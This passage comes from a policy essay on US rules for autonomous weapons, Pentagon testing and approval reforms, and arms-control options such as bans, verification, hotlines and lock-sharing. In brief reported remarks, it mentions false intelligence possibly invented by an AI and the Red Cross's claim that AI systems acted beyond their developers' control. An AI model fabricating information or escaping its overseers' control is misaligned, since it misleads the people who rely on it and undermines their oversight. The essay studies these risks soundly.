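Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could do. Before the weapon enters service, they must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. These demands conflict to some extent, because an intruder would also look for a quick way to change the weapon's software.

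Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them before formal development begins. Before fielding, they need approval from the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

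Several groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

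The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use a weapon as well as what the weapon can do. Just Security points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they could act autonomously, so only policy prevents them from doing so. A commander would need specific approval to use that ability, but changing a software setting is easier than installing a missing part.

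The exemption for defending crewed bases is more surprising given the record. It appears to cover automated air defences like Patriot, which has killed friendly pilots. The exemption exists because a crew under missile attack can't wait and such weapons have been used for decades. They still go through ordinary testing and legal review. But a weapon's age is a poor guide to how it will perform when many friendly aircraft are flying, and the senior review is where someone outside the programme would ask about that.

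The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, the weapons most likely to stay active longer or spread further than their owner intended.

### How much the senior review has mattered

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole carried over from the 2012 version of the directive. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Notification lets legislators object to a waiver but does not stop it.

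The review's strictness is hard to judge because few weapons may ever have gone through it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to do so. Breaking Defense (2023) could not establish whether any had by early 2023. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review. Developers may also have kept their designs within the exemptions to avoid it, in which case the requirement would have influenced designs even if no review took place.

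An expert interviewed by Breaking Defense thought the 2023 version of the review would encourage developers, since they now knew which criteria they had to meet. This seems right for programme managers who fear working for years on a weapon that someone may veto at the end. Critics, however, tend to describe the review as an obstacle or a formality.

A more practical worry is whether individual projects follow the rules. In GAO's survey of ten military AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ. The division that teaches those principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, leaving few people to explain the principles or check that projects follow them.

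### The overdue rewrite

NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, set a deadline of 3 September for the new version of the directive. That version was still not public by early December, so nobody outside the government can say what has changed, if anything. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the text without releasing it. NDTV reported that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement here is weak evidence for either explanation.

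In the order, the White House says it wants the directive to ensure that AI respects the chain of command, and wants the Pentagon to review the directive every year. The order also tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping rigorous testing. It calls for standard test methods within 120 days and, if Congress provides the money, an AI test range. A good range could shorten approvals without weakening them, because programmes often wait for somewhere realistic to test.

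A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could cause friendly fire. He also argued that an adversary would have a reason to manipulate a poorly tested American weapon into killing people in a country that hosts US forces. Even if the attack had no military value, the country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to those forces.

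Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He still wanted Congress to make human judgment over the use of force a legal requirement. These positions are consistent, because a military's interest in reliable weapons protects its own troops much better than it protects other people.

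Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers proposals for the annual defence bill. They would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS. A law is harder to rewrite in 90 days than a directive, so this would protect good rules but also make it harder to update any that go out of date quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expects any AI policy to need changing after six months.

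The uncertainty is a problem for weapons programmes because a developer starting now cannot know which rules will apply when the weapon is ready. Keeping the safeguards of the 2023 version is probably the cautious choice, because it is easy to relax software limits later but expensive to add anti-tamper hardware.

### When testing costs lives

In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. An early military assessment reportedly found that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect, and that the base had no weapon that could shoot down a drone. Soldiers at a base like that might well prefer an imperfect interceptor now to a better one in a year.

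The trade-off can go either way. Suppose a new interceptor would save two lives a month, so that six more months of testing costs 12 lives. Suppose also that the testing would cut the chance of a serious hidden flaw from 10% to 2%. Testing then saves

0.08 × deaths the flaw would cause.

If the flaw would kill 20 friendly people before anyone stopped the weapon, testing saves 1.6 lives on average and is not worth the delay. If every copy of the weapon shares the flaw and it would kill 500, testing saves 40 lives on average and is clearly worth the delay. Fielding a weapon without waiting for the test is therefore easiest to justify when the weapon stays in one place with a crew beside it, and hardest to justify for large fleets that run the same software far from anyone who could switch them off.

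Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 meant to speed up the use of weapons against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a counter-drone system. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change has created a new risk. Officials can also grant temporary or conditional approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. The Pentagon issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

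Much of this is sensible. Counting delay as a risk corrects a bias toward delay, because an official who approves a weapon that kills someone on their own side will face an inquiry, while one who holds up a request for a year usually will not. Temporary approval can also provide most of the benefit early. If a fifth of bases face 80% of the drone attacks, equipping only those bases during the six months of testing would save about ten of the 12 lives and expose far fewer friendly people to a hidden flaw.

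However, the memorandum may overcorrect by making requests easier to approve than to refuse, which could sway busy officials. According to the official release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, anyone who refuses a request must document the reason and send it to a central task force. The release mentions no such duty for anyone who approves one.

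Reusing old test results is dangerous in a different way, because an interceptor that proved safe at a desert outpost may be much less safe at a base beside a civilian airport. The share of false alarms depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby. The ban on repeated reviews allows a new review in such a case if officials treat the surroundings as part of the "use case". If they don't, the harm is limited because the rules on when troops may fire at drones stay the same.

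Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have argued that speed is already causing errors. In September, they asked for investigations into two reported failures, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. One was the strike in Minab, Iran, that reportedly relied on outdated map data. In the other, US forces called off an operation to intercept a target after false information, possibly invented by an AI, appeared in an intelligence report. Neither account is established, but in the second, someone evidently caught the error in time, as a further check is meant to do.

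### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous weapons. He argued that the pace of war was changing faster than the supply process. Until the command exists, a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it and try faster ways to buy weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and will use the results to decide which ones to expand.

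*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operating by 1 October. According to the memorandum, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation the planners want. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command himself, but its commander needs Senate confirmation and its budget and buying powers may need a new law.

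Unlike the Patriot programme, Project Agincourt puts operators and engineers together from the start. This could make weapons safer in one respect, because a crew that finds a display confusing might get it fixed within weeks.

Testing in combat exposes weapons to an adaptive enemy that no test range can fully imitate, and Ukraine has improved its drones this way. But it also puts friendly troops at risk if the weapons fail. A sound approach would start with a few weapons in a small area, with people close enough to stop them, and widen those limits only as the safety record grows. By the earlier formula, 300 combat missions without an attack on friendly forces would show only that the rate of such attacks is probably below 1% per mission, and only against that enemy and its current methods.

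The larger concern is who has the authority to reject a weapon. The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange". An organisation that promotes, buys and tests a weapon has a strong reason to treat a marginal result as a pass. A rival proposal in the Senate's defence bill would have the same problem, because it would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. Requiring several approvals gives less protection when the people giving them share a deadline, because the same pressure can influence them all.

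The Pentagon already has a separate office for this work, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Under the 2023 directive, that office judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have passed realistic tests, including tests against an opponent. In May 2025, Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

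## Arms control for weapons their owners may not control

A national directive binds only the government that issues it. Much of the pressure to field weapons early comes from rivals, and a government can reduce that pressure only by reaching an agreement with them. In theory, arms control, in which states agree to limit weapons or their use, should be easiest for weapons that endanger their owners, because a government loses little by giving up a weapon it can't trust, but history only partly supports this.

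### Weapons that states gave up and weapons they kept

Here is a rough sorting of some well-known cases:

| Weapon | Hard for its owner to limit? | Military value | What states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious germs | Yes | Low for states with nuclear weapons | Nearly all renounced them, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Poison gas | Partly | Low against an enemy who can reply in kind | Nearly all renounced it, but several broke the ban |
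| Anti-personnel mines | Yes | High on a threatened border | Most gave them up, but the largest powers did not |
| Expanding bullets | No | Low | Armies mostly gave them up |
| Blinding lasers | No | Low | Many states agreed to a ban before armies had fielded them widely |
| Guided missiles | No | High | Kept them |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, because of fallout | Very high | Nine states keep them |

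The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, fits the claim best. But the United States had other reasons for renouncing germ weapons, including doubts about their use in battle. The Soviet Union expanded its programme despite signing the treaty.

Poison gas is a weaker example of states holding back a weapon because they could not control it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use in war. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation explains this better than the risk of wind blowing gas back, because all three could drop gas from aircraft, far from their own troops. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, each time against an enemy who could not retaliate on the same scale.

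The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. About 160 states belong to it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. They had decided that D, the loss from going without the weapon, was larger than they once thought, although mines had become no safer for the side that lays them.

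The United States, Russia and China did accept a narrower rule on mines, in a 1996 protocol that covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The rule lets armies keep the mines if they make them easier to control, and it protects their own infantry as well as civilians.

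Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth examined many more cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They argue that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States are more likely to want one if a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. A weapon may seem horrible because, for example, it causes needless suffering, harms civilians or endangers international stability. A limit is more likely to work if the line between permitted and forbidden weapons is clear, if states can tell whether others are complying, and if few countries need to cooperate.

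Military value explains the table better than controllability does. Armies gave up expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which they could aim precisely, and kept nuclear weapons despite the fallout. However, once states have given up a weapon, it is easy to conclude that it had little value, and seven cases are too few to show which explanation is right. The two explanations also overlap, because a weapon that may harm its owner is worth less to that owner. Lack of control makes a ban more likely, but states may still keep a weapon they cannot fully control if its military advantage is large enough.

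### When a ban can hold

The earlier formula shows where an agreement could help. The figures are the same as before: a gain B of 10, a loss C of 990 if the weapon turns on its owner, and a loss D of 90 if a state faces a rival's weapon without having its own. If a rival has the weapon, a state should field its own when q, the chance that it turns on its owner, is below 10%. If no rival has it, the limit is 1%.

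If q is below 1%, a state therefore wants the weapon whatever its rivals do, and a ban would require it to give up something useful. If q is above 10%, no ban is needed. If q is between 1% and 10%, each state would field the weapon only because it expects its rivals to. If all of them believed a ban would hold, none would gain by breaking it.

Now suppose a state thinks there is a probability x that its rival is secretly cheating. The expected cost of going without the weapon is then xD, and the state will break the ban if

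x > (q(B + C) − B)/D.

| Chance that the weapon turns on its owner | Suspicion at which a state breaks the ban |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6% |
| 2% | 11% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 8% | 78% |

States can keep to a ban on a very unreliable weapon even if they strongly suspect others of cheating, but they can tolerate very little suspicion when the weapon is nearly good enough to use. A ban therefore needs better verification as engineers make the weapon safer for its owner. This pattern comes from invented numbers, but it may help explain the Soviet germ programme. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections that might have eased the suspicions of officials who thought the American renunciation of germ weapons was a trick.

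### The law on effects that nobody can limit

The law already forbids the use of some uncontrollable weapons. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that use a weapon "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol", so that it strikes military targets and civilians without distinction. A contagious disease is the standard example.

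The article applies less clearly to an autonomous weapon whose behaviour is hard to predict. A commander who sends a drone swarm after tanks in an empty desert may not know which tank it will hit, or when. But if the drones will run out of fuel before they can reach a village, the commander has limited their effects. The same swarm could be unlawful over a town. A weapon is unlawful everywhere only if nobody could use it within the rules, which is probably true of few autonomous weapons.

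Article 51 also prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander who has no idea what a weapon will do can't make that comparison. But the article doesn't specify how reliable the estimate must be. A weapon that is certain to kill two civilians and one with a 1% chance of killing 200 both have an expected toll of two, although most people would consider the second much less controlled.

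The article protects civilians, so it does not prohibit a weapon that endangers only the infantry of the army using it. Several states with advanced weapons, including the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye, have also not joined the protocol. The United States accepts that inherently indiscriminate weapons are illegal, but it does not accept every detail of the protocol as binding on all states.

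The draft *Rolling text* (2025), written by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS), would have covered unpredictable weapons more clearly than Article 51. It would have prohibited using lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. Article 51's sentence about effects does not include the word "anticipated." The draft also called for limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and for a way to deactivate it in time or have it deactivate or destroy itself. Many of these limits would also protect the owner's troops.

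### What the experts agreed in September

The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their final report on the night of 4 September 2026.

Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva produced a report that is not binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarized the report at a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. According to his summary, the report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and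 affirms that the law of war applies to it. It requires control and human judgment so that the weapon's use complies with the law. It also lists ways to reduce risk during a weapon's life and to keep people accountable.

The description of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the purpose a system was designed for does not matter. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, exempts some weapons from senior review because they are not intended to act autonomously.

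The chair also addressed the phrase "specific group of targets", which was a problem in the cases of the swarm and the scattered tanks. He said it means a group that the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. This is close to the American distinction and leaves the same doubt about a formation that breaks up after launch.

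The group removed a good deal from its text to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Brazil complained that the text also fails to recognise the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

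Another paragraph cut from the December draft told states to refrain from manufacturing, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, gives the chair's reasons for removing it. Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Chile, Cuba and New Zealand objected to the deletion, according to a United Nations transcript from that afternoon.

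A government may want reliable weapons but not support a treaty on controlling them, because it doesn't want other governments to judge whether its weapons are reliable enough. That could explain why the report doesn't mention predictability or reliability, even though militaries supposedly want both for their own sake. The White House's own memorandum on national security AI requires reliability, which suggests that Washington's caution is mostly about international obligations.

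### What the November conference decided

The parties held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. It ended in the early hours of 21 November after a night of negotiations. The experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

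Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules and wanted to finish them within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report).

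Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of a binding result, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). Their statements to the United Nations in September differed in tone:

- Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.
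- The United States praised the report and wanted more work on how existing law applies. It asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions.
- Israel was ready to continue talking but stressed that the report did not prejudge the legal form of any agreement.

HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Washington proposed spreading the negotiations over five years. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings during the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

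The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It argued in November that the matter had become more urgent during 2026, as AI systems proved able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. This is close to the worry that weapons could turn on their owners, although the Red Cross is mainly concerned with civilians.

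Most governments want to go further than the consensus allows. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly had already adopted a resolution on these weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Assembly resolutions aren't binding, but the Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote.

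Supporters of a treaty could therefore leave the consensus forum, as the supporters of the Ottawa Convention did. Singapore gave the main objection in September when it said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons stayed out. Supporters can answer that a treaty may stigmatise a weapon even among states that don't join. The United States, for example, bought no new anti-personnel mines for many years after 1997.

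Stigma may be enough to protect some civilians, but it does less to reduce the pressure rivals put on each other. Brazil and Austria giving up their weapons doesn't make Poland less afraid of Russia's. For weapons that states field mainly out of fear, a weak agreement that includes Russia and the United States could be more useful than a strong one without them, provided its limits change what those two countries do. The new mandate doesn't guarantee such limits.

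### Why inspectors can't count autonomy

Inspectors can verify limits on large weapons because the weapons are hard to hide and slow to build. A missile silo counted in one inspection, for example, would still be there a month later. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

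An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely steered one. Suppose a treaty requires every drone to wait for a person's approval before attacking, and 5% of a fleet of 1,000 break the rule. An inspector who could examine the software of 60 drones chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But if the owner can change the software overnight, the result is valid only for the day of the inspection, because the owner can install lawful software before the visit and remove it afterwards.

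The new description of autonomous weapons makes this harder in one respect. If "capable" refers to the hardware, almost any armed drone with a camera and a good processor might qualify. If it refers to the installed software, inspectors have to read that software.

Owners have good reasons to refuse inspections of their weapons' software. An inspector who learns how a weapon recognises tanks also learns how to disguise a tank from it, and one who finds a flaw in the command link may tell an army that wants to exploit it. On the last day of the experts' talks, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

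*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that arms control is possible only if inspections can expose cheating without revealing too much about weaknesses a rival could use. This is particularly hard with autonomous weapons because the code that inspectors would check for cheating also contains those weaknesses.

Cryptography could help a little. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of approved software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code but doesn't reveal the code itself. Later inspectors would only need to compare fingerprints. But someone would still have to examine the original code to know what the fingerprint stands for, and a dishonest owner could program the weapon to report the approved fingerprint while running different software. Every legitimate fix to the code would also change the fingerprint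 and need a new approval.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest four approaches: intrusive inspections, limits on a weapon's physical features, rules about observable behaviour, and limits on the computing hardware needed to develop advanced AI. Physical limits seem the most practical for the dangers described here. Inspectors could check that a drone's fuel tank is too small for it to reach a city, or that an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons has a cockpit and a crew. These features would limit what the weapon could do if its software failed, although checking them would not show whether the software is autonomous.

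Compliance with rules about behaviour can be checked without inspectors. If two navies agree that uncrewed boats will stay a kilometre from crewed ships, either can see a violation on radar. But the navy whose ship was approached may not know whether the boat was following orders, had malfunctioned or had been taken over by an intruder, and the right response could be different in each case.

### Helping a rival keep control

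A state fighting a war benefits if its enemy's weapons are easy to confuse, jam or take over. The same weakness can harm both sides in peacetime, because a hijacked or faulty weapon might start a war that neither wanted. A state that knows of a flaw in a rival's weapons therefore has reasons both to keep it secret and to help fix it.

Helping makes sense if

fall in the chance of accidental war × cost of that war > chance of deliberate war × value of the flaw in it.

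Suppose an accidental nuclear war would do 10,000 units of harm, and better locks on a rival's weapons would make one 0.1 percentage points less likely. Helping the rival improve its locks is then worth 10 units to a state. If a deliberate war has a 2% chance of happening, and exploiting the flaw in the current locks would be worth 300 units in that war, keeping the flaw secret is worth 6, so the state should help. Fixing a flaw in a small drone might make accidental war only 0.001 percentage points less likely, so helping would be worth 0.1. Even if that flaw were worth only 20 in a deliberate war, secrecy would be worth 0.4. Armies are therefore likely to share ways of preventing unauthorised nuclear launches, but not ways of making a drone harder to fool.

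The United States has faced this choice with nuclear weapons. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the idea of coded locks at a conference in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of it. In the 1990s, China reportedly asked for help with such locks and the United States refused. After the September 11 attacks, the United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons but withheld its most sensitive lock technology.

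In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Ding compares American decisions about whether to share technology for securing nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. He argues that these decisions depend partly on how complex the technology is. An official can explain the principle of a simple lock in a speech. A sophisticated lock sits deep inside a warhead, so engineers who help a rival build one have to work closely with the rival's engineers and may reveal how their own weapons work. Sharing complex technology therefore depends on trust between scientists as well as on the wishes of political leaders.

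Much the same applies to autonomous weapons. A state can publish general advice, such as giving each drone its own key or requiring two people to approve a change of target area, without exposing any particular weapon. Helping a rival test its target recognition would require detailed knowledge of the rival's system, and probably of the helper's too. General advice would do less good than direct help, but some of the failures described earlier, such as unencrypted drone video, came from neglecting well-known precautions.

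Sharing control technology may also lead a rival that trusts its locks to spread its weapons over more bases or keep them ready to fire, and a lower q makes any weapon more attractive. This drawback matters more for weapons that a rival might otherwise abandon than for nuclear weapons, which China and Pakistan would have kept with or without American locks.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

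Keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control was easier for Biden and Xi to agree on than most questions about AI. An accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for both countries, and neither had announced a plan to let a machine decide on a launch. Britain, France and the United States had already made a similar commitment in 2022. Critics can fairly say that Biden and Xi only ruled out something they did not intend to do anyway.

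The statement is also brief. It doesn't define human control, set up inspections or bind later leaders, and Biden left office two months later. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI warning still makes the decision, but may have little basis for questioning the warning. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had such a basis in 1983, when he correctly judged that a satellite report of five American missiles was false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more.

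Even so, the statement has some practical use. A Chinese or American officer who opposes automating a launch system can now cite a commitment by their own head of state. The two governments could also extend it without inspecting each other's software, for example by promising to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft and submarines. Russia, which has developed an uncrewed nuclear-armed submarine, would probably refuse to join.

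### Hotlines, markings and shared tests

Smaller steps don't require states to give up any weapon. In September the United States told the other parties to the convention that voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to autonomous weapons would build confidence and be useful in themselves. Horowitz and Scharre earlier proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies about dangerous behaviour at sea.

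An incident hotline would let a government explain that an attack was a malfunction before the other side retaliates. The difficulty is that a government that attacked on purpose could say the same. Suppose the victim initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a strike was an accident. If a government always calls after an accident and calls half the time after a deliberate attack, the call raises that chance to

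0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%.

Suppose the caller also grounds its other drones and hands over flight records, which a deliberate attacker would do only 10% of the time. The chance that this was an accident rises to 81%. A hotline therefore works better if the two sides agree beforehand what evidence will come with the call. Flight records may reveal secrets about the weapon, but grounding a fleet for a day reveals little.

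A hotline only helps if the other side answers. When US forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A machine may also do its damage before officials can talk. A hotline can still prevent escalation after that, since governments usually take longer to decide whether to go to war than machines take to act.

States could also mark autonomous systems, for example with special lights on uncrewed boats or a radio signal that identifies the owner and shows whether anyone is steering. A captain who knows that a nearby boat is autonomous might keep farther away and treat a sudden turn as a possible fault. Estonian prosecutors could not establish where the drone that hit a power plant came from. Ownership marks might have helped them if the marks had survived the crash.

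But a signal helps an enemy find the boat and decide how to deceive it. A state could also put false markings on a crewed boat, or behave aggressively and blame the software. For these reasons, armies would almost certainly switch the signals off in wartime. Markings are more useful in peacetime, in crowded waters such as the South China Sea, where navies want to avoid collisions and are not usually hiding their ships.

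States could agree on test standards for the weapon itself, such as requiring an autonomous weapon to stop reliably when its link fails or when it leaves its assigned area. Rivals have accepted a numerical requirement before, in the 1996 mine protocol.

Autonomous weapons are harder to test than mines, though, and one could pass every agreed test and still fail against an enemy who had studied the tests. States might also publish only good results, or agree on a standard so low that it makes bad weapons look acceptable. Publishing detailed failures, on the other hand, would show rivals where to attack.

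States could reduce that risk by sharing their test methods while keeping the results secret. This would not prove that anyone's weapons are safe, but a state could adopt a good test from a rival without trusting the rival. The easiest functions to standardise, such as stopping when the link fails, are also those that an army has most reason to want in its own weapons.
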